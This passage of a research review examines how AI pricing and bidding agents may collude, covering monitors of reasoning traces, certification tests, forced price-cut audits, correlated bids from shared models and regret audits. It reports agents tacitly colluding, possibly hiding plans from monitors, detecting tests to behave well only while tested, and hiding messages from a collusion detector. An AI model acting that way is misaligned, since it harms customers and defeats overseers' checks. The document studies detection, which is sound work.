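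But explicit warnings like this were rare. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. A monitor that sampled a few sentences would probably miss them all. Such sentences are also not evidence of wrongdoing by themselves, since an honest shopkeeper may want to avoid a price war too.

Riemer and colleagues tested monitors more directly, by asking models to judge traces. When they told the small DeepSeek model to collude, the average suspicion score rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10. But when they altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive, none of the seven judge models tracked the change. This is a serious failure, though the evidence comes from artificial changes to one small model.

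A trace that describes a plan to keep prices high is good grounds for an investigation, but the absence of such a plan is poor evidence of innocence. Anyone can collect posted prices, but outsiders need the firm or its agent provider to hand over traces, so it makes sense for an authority to start with price screens and ask for traces where a screen raises suspicion. Screens can also miss cases. A test for steady prices would probably have caught Sonnet 4.5 in the three-firm run, but it could have missed GPT-5, whose prices recovered after a price war in the middle of its run.

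### Telling agents that they are watched

Riemer and colleagues tested whether a regulator could deter collusion by announcing that it is monitoring. They added a sentence to the small DeepSeek model's instructions saying that the government was monitoring the agent's behaviour, its thoughts or both, to make sure it wasn't colluding. They ran 20 games for each version and recorded the collusion index.

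| Main instruction | No warning | Behaviour watched | Thoughts watched | Both watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit; cooperation with the rival is often important | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Riemer and colleagues conclude that the warnings generally reduced collusion, but only marginally. Even that may overstate the effect, because the margins of error overlap for every reduction in the table, including the fall from 0.44 to 0.28. In the only clear change, the index rose from 0.32 to 0.62 when the instructions suggested cooperation and the agent was told that its thoughts were being watched.

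Despite this increase, the judge's average suspicion score for the reasoning traces only rose from 3.82 to 3.86 out of 10. The model may have learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning, or it may have taken the warning as a reminder that collusion was an option. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also provides little evidence about current leading models, which follow instructions much better, as GPT-5.4's response to the ban on collusion shows.

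### The case for certification

Since neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's reasoning reliably reveals collusion, Riemer and colleagues want agents to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. They would keep the test scenarios off the public internet and change them often, so that developers can't train agents for them. An agent would have to earn competitive profits by charging sensible prices. This rule would exclude the small DeepSeek model, which sometimes scored low because it overpriced so badly that it lost customers.

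The agent would also have to face many kinds of rivals. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the profit-focused agent charged less against an agent told about undercutting than against a copy of itself, so a test with only one opponent could give the wrong impression.

The certificate would cover one set of instructions, and any later change to the instructions or the model would void it. Even small changes can matter, since one sentence in its instructions was enough to bring GPT-4's profits close to a monopolist's. But the rule would burden a small shop that adjusts its agent's instructions every week. Running the tests need not cost much, since Garra's whole set of experiments cost about $100, but designing secret tests that resemble real markets would be expensive.

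The most important dispute is whether a simple game predicts behaviour in a real market. Critics say that real markets have uncertain demand, different costs and new competitors. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets also have steady customers and familiar rivals, which make collusion easier. When they added random changes of up to 50% to demand, the index stayed at about 0.46. Adding a third firm had a larger effect, lowering the index from 0.44 to 0.15, and Garra found that an active new competitor pushed prices below the competitive benchmark. A two-firm test could therefore fail agents that would do no harm in a crowded market. Certification makes most sense where there are few sellers and it is hard for new ones to enter.

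Another objection is that firms may lawfully watch and match their rivals' prices, so forbidding an agent to do the same would be unfair. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law permits this partly because people can rarely keep it up. Their answer depends on evidence that agents can do so consistently, which varies by model. GPT-5.4 needed just one instruction to price competitively. This weakens the claim that reasoning agents are predisposed to collude, but it also suggests that a firm with a good model could pass the test easily.

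Others argue that existing law is enough if courts look at effects instead of intent. That approach would face the same problem as the screens, because high prices have many innocent causes. Certification avoids part of this problem, since the tester sets costs and demand and therefore knows the competitive price.

In 2023, Clark and Ershov proposed that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that respond to a rival's price cut in a way designed to keep prices high. An agent might detect such a test and behave well only while it lasts. Riemer and colleagues later compared this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only during emissions tests. They suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected the test, though they haven't shown that this works for pricing agents. Continuing to screen prices after certification would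 be a sensible backup.

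## Pricing agents: testing whether they punish a rival's price cut

Price screens and certification tests judge an agent by the prices it charges. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that prices alone cannot show collusion. Members of a cartel keep prices high to share what a monopolist would earn. Each member is tempted to undercut the others, so high prices last only if the others punish any member that does, usually by cutting their own prices until undercutting is unprofitable. If nobody would punish a price cut, something else is keeping prices high, such as agents misreading the market.

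Economists held this view before language models existed. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. High prices can have other causes, such as a minimum price that a firm has lobbied the government to impose. Even proof of punishment would not prove an offence, because competition law forbids agreements between firms rather than the strategies themselves.

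Punishment is hard to observe when the threat of it works, because neither agent cuts its price. If two agents keep their prices at $1.81 for a year, their records contain no price cut and so no response to one. Tran and Yu therefore make one agent cut its price to see whether the other punishes it.

### Forcing an agent to cheat

Tran and Yu use the standard pricing game, in which the product costs $1, the competitive price is about $1.47 and a monopolist would charge about $1.92. They stop a game partway through and copy the whole market, including each agent's instructions, price history and notes. In one copy, they cut one agent's next price by 10%. Both copies then run for several rounds with the same random numbers. The rival should behave identically in both until it sees the cut, so any difference in its behavior after that is its response to the cut.

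Suppose both firms charge $1.81 and Tran and Yu force one of them down to $1.63. They score the response by dividing the fall in the rival's next price by the size of the cut. A rival that also drops to $1.63 scores 1, and one that stays at $1.81 scores 0. Even a firm that maximizes only its current profit lowers its price somewhat when a competitor becomes cheaper, so a response counts as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that firm's. In this game such a firm scores between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut, and 0.43 at $1.81.

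The demand formula shows what each response costs the cheat. Its profit rises from about $32.80 to $36.70 in the round when it cuts. If it then goes back to $1.81, the result depends on the rival:

| Rival's next price | Score | Cheat's profit in the next round | Cheat's gain or loss over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.81 | 0 | $32.80 | +$3.90 |
| $1.73 | 0.43 | $28.60 | −$0.30 |
| $1.63 | 1 | $23.00 | −$5.90 |

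Matching a rival's price cut for a single round is enough to make the cut unprofitable. A shop that promises to match any lower price would also score 1, so a high score isn't evidence of bad intent.

Tran and Yu also test placebos, which are agents that cannot collude. One kind is instructed to maximise profit in the current round only, so it has no reason to make threats or respond to them. The open model Qwen3-32B followed a cut by 0.51, more than a firm maximising current profit would. But its placebo followed by 0.48, so the response was probably not a threat. Fish and colleagues had earlier found that their GPT-4 agents tended slightly to follow their rival's previous price, which could be a sign of punishment. Another placebo casts doubt on this kind of evidence, because a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same tendency twice as strongly when its goal was only current-round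 profit.

Changing the currency unit tests whether an agent sets prices by fixed habit. If every cost and value in the market is ten times as large, an agent that understands the market should charge ten times as much. When the product cost $1, Qwen3-32B charged about $1.91, almost exactly the monopoly price, which on its own would have suggested a cartel. When the product cost $10, it charged about $15.90, much closer to the competitive price of $14.70 than to the monopoly price of $19.30.

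Finally, the audit has to detect agents known to punish. Tran and Yu told agents running on Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a round at the competitive price, and these agents scored 1.72. The audit worked less well in a simulated financial market, where colluding traders would keep their orders small to avoid moving the price. When traders could see only the total of all orders, those told to punish often reacted to random orders from outsiders, and the audit found no significant response to real cheating.

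### Simple learning algorithms

A Q-learner keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each pair of previous prices, and fills it in by trial and error over millions of rounds. Tran and Yu's Q-learners settled at about $1.80 and answered a rival's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, so the rival lost money. Calvano and colleagues first reported such price wars in 2020, and Schildknecht reproduced them in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026).

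In the financial market, Q-learners held back their orders nearly as much as a cartel would, but when one cheated, it profited and its rivals didn't react. The Q-learners held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Random bad luck made some large orders look unprofitable, and the algorithms stopped trying them.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, doubt that Q-learners punish cheating even in the pricing game. They trained 1,024 pairs and confirmed that a one-round price cut lost money in 92% of them. They then calculated the most profitable plan against each rival, allowing the cheating agent to change its price any number of times. These plans raised profits by an average of 17.5%, but the agents had missed them because they had stopped experimenting. As in Tran and Yu's tests, rivals also cut their prices after an agent raised its own,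 which would be unusual in a cartel. Pairing agents that had trained separately lowered the average price from about $1.78 to $1.53.

The two sets of results are compatible because Tran and Yu count as punishment any response that makes a one-round cut unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. But a one-round test shows only that one way of cheating is unprofitable. Tran and Yu acknowledge that it can also miss punishment if an agent reacts only to large or persistent cuts. An auditor should probably also try longer cuts and price rises. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could find the exact best plan because their agents remembered only the last two prices and so faced only 225 situations. A language model reads a long history and its own notes, so an auditor can test only a selection of plans.

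### Small language models trained for profit

In reinforcement learning, a model plays many games and is trained to make its more profitable choices more often. Tran and Yu used it mainly on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that typically charged $8.60 before training and earned almost nothing. They trained copies of the model against different rivals, then had each trained copy play against itself.

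| Rival during training | Price against a copy of itself | Score | Does a 10% cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | $1.50 | 0 | No, because the price is already near the competitive level |
| A program that repeats the model's last price | $2.00 | 0 | Yes, in all three training runs |
| A program that keeps cheating | $2.00 in seven of nine training runs | 1 | No in four of those seven, yes in three |

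The model that trained against itself learned to add 50 cents to its cost and ignore its rival. It still added about 50 cents when the product cost $10.

The second model learned to keep its price high because the program copied every cut one round later, which made undercutting pointless. But the program never cut first, so the model never learned to respond to a cut. When two copies of this model compete, neither undercuts the other, although either could gain about $8.70 by doing so.

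The third model faced a program that cut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half the rounds. It learned to copy the lower price because doing so immediately raised its profit. Two copies of the model therefore match each other's cuts. In four of the nine training runs, this made a 10% cut unprofitable. In three, the copies took turns charging the lower price, so the one that cut first was cheaper every other round and profited from the cut. In the remaining two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

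In the runs that settled at $2.00, both of these models earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so neither a price screen nor a certification test based only on prices and profits could tell them apart. Tran and Yu also put one of each in the same market, and the audit correctly identified the enforcer. The model trained against the cheat matched its competitor's cut in full, while the other ignored cuts.

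Enforcement was weak even where it worked. A firm that cuts its price by 10% from $2.00 gains about $8.80 in the first round, then loses about $9.70 in the next if its rival matches the cut. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, because $2.00 is above the monopoly price and both firms earn more if they charge slightly less. Cuts of 20% lost money. With only nine runs, the true share of training runs that produce an enforcer could be from 14% to 79%.

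None of the language models learned to start the costly price war that would have stopped the cheating program, even though doing so would have been profitable overall. They hardly ever tried it. In each run, Qwen3-0.6B started a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. When Tran and Yu forced a price war into one response in ten, the model learned to use it, but in three of four runs it did so mostly in situations like those where they had forced it. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do when a competitor behaves unexpectedly.

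These experiments also suggest how a firm could accidentally create an agent that punishes price cuts. The firm might train its agent against cheating rivals only to make the agent harder to exploit. If a competitor then uses the same agent, the two copies may keep prices high together.

### Thirteen prompted models

Tran and Yu also tested thirteen models that had instructions for the game but no training in it. Of the nine that played the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. None of the ten that traded in the financial market punished it unless told to. Two of the 140 tests in that market were positive, and chance alone would produce about three.

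GPT-5.2 played eight sessions of 100 rounds against itself. On average it matched a 10% price cut in full, scoring 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a firm maximising current profit. Only two of the eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, about $1.81 and $1.87, with profits roughly 1.5 times the competitive level. In another session, both agents settled at about $2.56, so far above the monopoly price that they earned only 61% of the competitive profit. Of the other five sessions, two settled at low prices, two ended with prices still falling, and one had very unequal prices. Average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Agents that are ready to punish price cuts still have to settle on the same high price to form a cartel.

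Tran and Yu rebuilt the two cartel-like sessions from saved records and forced six price cuts in each. The rival matched all twelve. In the $1.81 session, one agent wrote in its notes that its aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu then repeated the test with the same notes but told the agents to maximise profit in the current round only. The score fell to 0.40, about what a firm maximising current profit would score, although the notes still included the instruction to match cuts.

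The cuts lost about as much money with the changed instructions as with the original ones, partly because the cheat's own later prices changed too. Tran and Yu therefore base their verdict on the size of the response rather than the cheat's loss. The evidence is limited because they chose the two sessions for their prices after seeing the results and tested the changed instructions on only four cuts.

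The agents' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did punish a rival's price cuts. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. A monitor that searched reasoning traces for threats would have flagged both GPT-5.2 and these open models.

The tests included no leading models from companies other than OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 is far from the newest. The most recent OpenAI model in the tests, GPT-5.5, played only the financial game, where it traded competitively.

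### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs the agent with the same model version and instructions, its complete price history and any notes it keeps. Tran and Yu rebuilt GPT-5.2's sessions from such records, so an agent provider that saved them could do the same. Cost isn't much of an obstacle, as all the GPT-5.2 experiments cost $109 in total.

Repeatability is a bigger problem. If nobody forces a price cut, two copies of a market should behave identically. On Tran and Yu's own servers, copies of Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in 94–98% of cases. Copies of GPT-5.4-nano, run through OpenAI's API, agreed in only 23–45%, because OpenAI tries to repeat answers on request but doesn't guarantee it. These random differences don't bias the average response, but they mean an auditor needs many more trials to distinguish a response from noise.

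In a real market, the two agents usually belong to different firms. An auditor with access to only one of them could still measure its first response by showing it a history in which its competitor's last price was 10% lower. Following a price war over several rounds would take both agents, or one agent and a realistic substitute for the other. If nobody can copy the agent, Tran and Yu suggest testing it in a replica of its market or comparing forced cuts across similar real markets, with larger margins of error.

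Other methods need different access. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) requires the trained algorithm but not its code, its training data or any knowledge of the competitive price. It maps how prices move from each possible situation to the next. When firms collude, the routes back to the usual price tend to pass through a few situations in which the firms punish each other. Making such a map is practical for a Q-learner but hardly for a language model. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes retraining one algorithm while its competitors stay fixed, to see whether it learns to exploit them. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, test the data a seller has collected, so they don't need access to the agent.

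### Who could demand access

A firm can audit its own agent or make testing a condition of buying one, but an authority needs a legal power to require tests. In Britain, *Part 1 Digital Markets* of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act allows the CMA to require a specified test or demonstration, or a change in a firm's usual conduct. In principle, the CMA might be able to order a copied-market test, or even a temporary price cut to see how competitors react. But according to the government's *Commentary on provisions of Act*, the regime covers only firms that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status", so it does not cover an ordinary retailer with a pricing agent.

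In *Refining our competition regime*, the UK Department for Business and Trade consulted between January and March 2026 on giving the CMA stronger powers to investigate algorithms across its competition and consumer work. Firms might have to simulate their algorithms' outputs or demonstrate how they work, according to Osborne Clarke's *Competition, antitrust and trade*, which warns of a significant burden on businesses. The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response supports the vast majority of the package, while the law firm Cleary Gottlieb opposed extending the algorithm powers. In Australia, *Algorithmic Collusion and Scrutiny* (2020) had already proposed letting the competition regulator test algorithms for anticompetitive effects and request data before it suspects a particular firm.

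Tran and Yu concede that designers can learn from the published audit what an auditor will look for. Even if auditors had access, a firm could train its agent to ignore a single 10% cut and punish the second one, which is another reason to vary the tests.

### Customers pay the high price either way

One objection to testing for punishment is that high prices hurt customers whether or not anyone enforces them. In Tran and Yu's trained pairs, customers pay $2.00, 53 cents above the competitive price, with or without enforcement. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that a regulator may want to limit the harm from high prices even where tacit collusion is legal. A test for punishment will also find none in an algorithm that never reacts to its competitors, a case that *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses.

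Tran and Yu reply that the remedy depends on whether the agents enforce the price. If they don't, a firm that cuts its price will earn more, so a new competitor or an agent that experiments more may be enough to bring prices down. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that separating their Q-learners destroyed most of the coordination, although agents that keep learning can rebuild it over tens of thousands of rounds. If the agents do enforce the price, a firm that cuts will lose money, and someone has to change the rule that makes them retaliate. One sentence in GPT-5.2's instructions was enough to change it, so Tran and Yu accept that the distinction matters less for agents than for human cartels.

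The reply justifies running the audit once prices look too high, but it doesn't justify ignoring high prices that agents maintain without punishing price cuts. A law that banned only the punishment would not apply to the pair that charges $2.00 and never responds to a cut. It might also apply to GPT-5.2 agents in sessions where prices were low and customers had lost little.

An authority could instead act on prices directly. In one of Garra's simulations, a regulator imposed penalties based on the expected damage to customers, which shrank as prices fell towards the competitive level. The regulator doesn't need access to the agents to do this but, as with a margin screen, it needs to know the competitive price.

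## Bidding agents built on the same model, and what auction records can show

Price screens flag prices that are too high, and Tran and Yu's audit tests whether agents punish a price cut. Two bidding agents can cost a seller money without charging high prices or punishing price cuts, because their bids rise and fall together. This can happen by accident if two firms build their agents on the same language model. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) examines this possibility. A "marginal" is the pattern of one bidder's bids taken alone, and the title refers to bidders whose separate records all look competitive.

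### How correlated bids cost the seller money

Suppose two shoe companies bid for advertising slots. The higher bid wins, and the winner pays what it bid. Each company's bids are spread evenly between $0 and $1. If the bids are independent, the chance that both are below an amount *x* is *x* × *x*, and the highest bid averages 2/3 of a dollar. If the two bids are always equal, the highest bid is that shared amount, which averages 1/2 of a dollar.

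| How the two bids relate | Average highest bid | Each company's own bids |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 50 cents | evenly spread from $0 to $1 |
| Independent | 67 cents | evenly spread from $0 to $1 |
| Opposite (one bids 30 cents when the other bids 70) | 75 cents | evenly spread from $0 to $1 |

Over 1,000 slots, the seller gets about $667 from the independent bidders and $500 from the identical ones. Neither company bids less on average, but the seller earns less from identical bidders because when one bid is low, the other is too. The last row shows that taking turns bidding high would help the seller, although one might expect bidders who want to pay less to do this.

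Correlated bidders usually gain what the seller loses, even when outsiders also bid. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, two strongly correlated bidders faced two independent ones. The correlated pair won slightly less often (48.7% of auctions instead of 50%) but made more profit because it paid less when it won. But when an outsider always bid the same high amount, the pair's profit fell along with the seller's revenue.

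### What one bidder's record cannot reveal

Xu and colleagues prove that no test of a single bidder's record can detect this kind of correlation. A test that flags 5% of honest bidders will also flag exactly 5% of correlated ones, however much data it has. In a simulation with 20,000 auctions and two perfectly correlated bidders, a set of single-bidder tests raised an alarm 2% of the time, while a test that compared the two bidders' records detected the correlation every time.

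The proof is exact, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that each bidder's bids, taken alone, follow the same pattern as they would under competition. If a shared model also bids too low, a price screen might still detect this. The second is that whatever the bidders have in common varies independently from one auction to the next. If both agents react to market conditions that last for hours, each one's high bids will come in runs, which a single-bidder test can detect. The proof also does not cover tests that compare bidders, which cartel investigators have used for years.

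Tran and Yu measure how one agent responds to another, so the paper goes too far in claiming that every published method for detecting algorithmic collusion examines one agent's prices at a time. But their audit would also find nothing in this case, since agents that share a model can bid alike without reacting to each other.

### Whether agents on one model really bid alike

In an experiment, Xu and colleagues gave each of twenty models from nineteen developers three different prompts, as three firms might, to make sixty agents. Every agent bid on the same 200 invented orders at each of five sampling temperatures. Sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.

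Any two sensible bidders will offer more for a better order, so the researchers first removed the part of each bid that the order itself explained. They used six features, including the order's size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders. They then measured the correlation between what was left of each pair's bids, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always move together. These are the results under their strictest method:

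| Temperature | Two agents on one model | 95% interval | Two agents on different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

The paper's headline figures, +0.053 against +0.0001, come from a temperature of 0.3, the only setting at which the correlation was clearly above zero. It disappeared at 1.0, a common default. At 0.3, it also varied between developers, from +0.17 to −0.05.

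The paper is inconsistent about whether the effect of temperature is statistically significant. The abstract gives a *p*-value of 0.002, which would make a chance result very unlikely, but the introduction says the trend is not statistically significant. The two statements probably come from different tests described in the appendix. A test that uses every pair of agents at every temperature gives 0.002, and one that uses only the five averages gives 0.083. The first test uses far more of the data, so the correlation probably weakens as temperature rises. The abstract's claim that it falls steadily is less certain, because under the strictest method nearly all of the fall happens below a temperature of 0.6.

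Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature. The drawback for firms is that higher temperatures also made the agents' bids more erratic. The spread of their bids rose from 10.1 at the lowest setting to 18.1 at the highest.

A correlation of 0.053 does little harm by itself. If the unexplained part of each bid follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10, that correlation lowers the average winning bid between two bidders by about 15 cents, compared with $5.64 for perfect correlation. Most of the twenty models were small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so the experiment doesn't show how today's leading models would bid.

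How a firm instructs its agent may matter more than which model it uses. In *Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026), agents bid for advertising slots in chatbot conversations on behalf of outdoor brands. The agents bid separately but received the same information about demand. The correlation between rival bids was +0.78 when the agents were instructed to judge the conversation and +0.06 when they were instructed to calculate a bid.

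The task matters too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although the models came from three different companies. Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with bidding by saying that a forecast has a right answer that every good model approaches, while a bid does not. This is plausible, but Spiro measured errors, and a common right answer doesn't by itself explain why models miss it in the same direction, though common training data might.

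### Block-building auctions on Ethereum

Comparing bidders requires a record of all the bids, including the losing ones, which auction houses rarely publish. Such records do exist for block auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many computers maintain together. Every twelve seconds one of these computers, called the proposer, adds a new block of transactions. *Boost+* (2026) describes how the proposer typically outsources the assembly of the block. Specialist firms called builders each assemble a block and bid to have it used. They can afford to pay because the order of transactions is valuable, for instance to a trader who wants to buy just before a price rises. The proposer is the seller, and the intermediaries that pass on the bids publish them.

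Xu and colleagues collected 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days. Builders don't use language models to bid, so these data provide no evidence about shared models. They show how strongly bids correlate in a real market, and therefore how strong a correlation must be to stand out.

The builders' bids were highly correlated even after the researchers removed what public information explained. To flag only 5% of the pairs that share at least 1,000 auctions, an alarm would have to be set at a correlation of about +0.91. If honest builders bid independently, the threshold could be much lower, because after 20,000 shared auctions any correlation above about +0.03 would be too large to blame on chance.

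Some of this correlation arises because one company may lawfully bid under several names. Leaving out the pairs known to belong to one operator lowered the threshold to +0.81, although another passage in the paper gives +0.905 after a similar clean-up. Leaving out pairs that tended to submit their bids at the same moment lowered it to +0.50. That last step assumes that such pairs share equipment, so +0.50 is too low if some of them are real competitors.

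Other innocent causes of correlated bids probably remain. A trader who sends the same profitable bundle of transactions to three builders can raise all three bids at once. In Sheng and Guo's main advertising experiment, two brands' bids for the same conversation were also correlated (+0.66), because both brands knew when demand was high.

Watching for longer doesn't help. The researchers compared results from 100 auctions with those from 3,000 for 55 pairs of builders that had met in at least 3,000 auctions. The correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the threshold an alarm would need fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. This is because more data makes the measurement of each pair more precise without making honest pairs any less alike.

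An alarm set at +0.50 would miss a correlation of +0.053, even though the same kind of test worked perfectly in simulation. It would also miss more serious cases. Xu and colleagues estimate that a group of five builders with correlations just below the alarm threshold could cost proposers 4.6% of their revenue if the threshold is +0.50, and 10.6% if it is about +0.91. For a group of two, the loss would be under 1%.

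Another weakness of the baseline is that nobody has established that the builders in it are honest. The researchers call them lawful or unattributed, but if some of them are colluding, the threshold is too high and their collusion is harder to detect.

Detectors that don't use bids can have the same problem. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) tests a detector that looks for concepts shared by a particular pair of agents. The detector separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly when agents hid messages in ordinary discussion. It did worst in scenarios where agents had different jobs, such as a developer and three reviewers, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts.

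### Why the number of comparisons grows so fast

A test of single bidders examines 39 records in this market. A test of pairs has to examine 39 × 38 / 2 = 741, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of bidders:

| Bidders | Pairs | Innocent pairs flagged at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 741 | about 37 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 25,000 |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | about 2.5 million |

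If 1,000 pairs of the 10,000 agents really were coordinating, and the test caught every one, only about 0.04% of its alerts would be correct. The problem is worse for larger groups because there are more possible combinations to test. There are 9,139 ways to choose three bidders from 39, and about 167 billion ways to choose three from 10,000.

An auditor can raise the threshold until there is only a 5% chance of any false alarm among all the pairs. If honest bids were independent and each pair shared 20,000 auctions, going from 39 bidders to 10,000 would raise the threshold only from about 0.03 to 0.05, by the approximation that Xu and colleagues use. But most pairs in a large market will rarely meet. With 100 shared auctions, the threshold for 10,000 bidders would be about 0.65. Even on Ethereum, only 164 of the 741 pairs had met in 1,000 or more auctions.

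The auditor therefore needs to narrow the search. A marketplace operator could start with pairs of bidders that often compete for the same goods or, if it knows which model each bidder uses, with bidders that share one.

### A proven cartel that mostly passed

Joint tests can also miss deliberate collusion. Between 1999 and 2005, road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino met every week to decide who would win each contract, under a written agreement. In *Swimming in Dark Water*, Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) applied two standard tests to the cartel's bids. Because they knew the firms had colluded, they could count how many pairs of firms each test missed.

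One test predicts each firm's bid from evidence about costs, such as its distance from the site and how much work it already has, then checks whether the errors in its predictions for two firms are correlated. It flagged 17 of 103 colluding pairs and, after the cartel collapsed, 4 of 47 pairs. The rate was about twice as high during the collusion, but the test still missed 83% of the colluding pairs. The other test checks whether firms respond to costs in the same way, as competitors should. It flagged 33% of the colluding pairs and 54% of the pairs after the collapse, the reverse of what a useful test would show, though the later sample had only 26 pairs.

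The cartel was hard to detect because it usually gave contracts to firms with low costs and arranged the losing bids in a believable order. Imhof and colleagues reported results without correcting for the number of pairs tested, because doing so would have made the tests miss even more collusion.

Prices would have been a much better clue. The cartel raised them by at least 45%, and once it ended the lowest bids fell to roughly 30 percentage points below the engineers' estimates. Xu and colleagues describe the reverse case, where the bids move together but each bidder's own bids look normal. An authority that used only price screens or only joint tests would miss one of these cases. But the engineers' estimates were a poor benchmark while the cartel lasted, because the engineers had grown used to its prices.

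### Regret audits

In 2024, Hartline and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one seller's records. It checks whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one price with another. Suppose a hotel charges $120 on weekdays and $90 at weekends. An auditor works out what the hotel would have earned if it had charged another price, say $110, every time it charged $120, and does the same for $90. If the best replacement for $120 would have earned $6 more on each of the five weekday nights, and no replacement for $90 would have earned more, the hotel's "calibrated regret" is $30 a week, or about $4.29 a night.

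A competitive seller should have little regret, because it already charges roughly what is best for it given its rivals' prices. A seller that helps keep prices high has large regret, because it passes up the extra profit it could make by undercutting. The audit has to test replacing each price separately. If it only compared a hotel's earnings with those from one fixed price all week, the hotel could pass while overcharging on weekdays, because varying its prices earns more than any single price would.

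The audit is designed to allow prices to move together. Hotels in a business district, for example, all know that demand is higher during the week, so they charge more on the same days. Hartline and colleagues argue that no reasonable definition of collusion could forbid this.

It is hard to estimate what the hotel would have sold at prices it never charged. The 2024 version of the audit required a pricing algorithm to try every price occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) dropped that requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. Their audit assumes the worst case for untested prices that is consistent with the data, and a seller passes if its regret is low even then. They also found that simple learning algorithms that had settled on high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor accepted that their costs might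 be much higher.

A regret audit can also miss correlated bidders. Xu and colleagues point out that real bids vary in ways nobody can explain, and some of this variation may be error. An honest bidder that sometimes bids too high for no good reason has some regret, so an auditor has to tolerate that much or fail everyone. In their simulations, correlated bidders had less regret than honest ones. This is because when unexplained variation pushes a bidder's bid up, its correlated rival's bid tends to be high as well, so the higher bid is less wasteful. An audit lenient enough to pass honest bidders therefore passes the correlated ones too.

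The researchers checked this in simulations of several kinds of market but have no general proof. The claim also assumes that the unexplained variation is error. If honest bidders vary their bids for good reasons that an auditor can't see, they might have little regret, and a stricter audit might be possible. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that regret audits can still catch other faults, by identifying sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes or have learned to answer a rival's move in kind.

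### Counting independent decision-makers

The strongest correlations between builders on Ethereum came from lawful common control. Five pairs of builders had correlations of up to +0.992 and almost never outbid each other for the lead, and in each pair both names belonged to the same operator. An alarm for collusion would flag these pairs first. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to separate collusion from lawful common control.

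If a third, independent company joins the two shoe companies that always bid the same amount, the average highest bid returns to 67 cents. That is the same as with two independent bidders, because the three companies make only two separate bidding decisions.

The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the bidders' shares. Here, a bidder's share is how often it had the leading bid. Four bidders with equal shares give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If two of them turn out to be one company, the index is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375.

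| How the researchers grouped the bidders | Groups | Index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each name separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15 |
| Names with a known common operator together | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Names that bid very similarly together as well | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

A market that appears to have the equivalent of 15 equal competitors may really have about four. A competition authority could consider this when it reviews a merger, and a seller could look for more bidders, without either having to prove misconduct first.

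The figures are shaky because they come from a single day, and the records of common operators cover only half of the 48 builders active that day, since a builder that never wins can't be matched to an operator. The result also depends on how share is measured. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) counted the blocks that builders produced between January 2024 and April 2025, and the top three made 85.9% of them. Even without grouping builder names by operator, those counts imply an index of at least 0.31, higher than any figure in the table.

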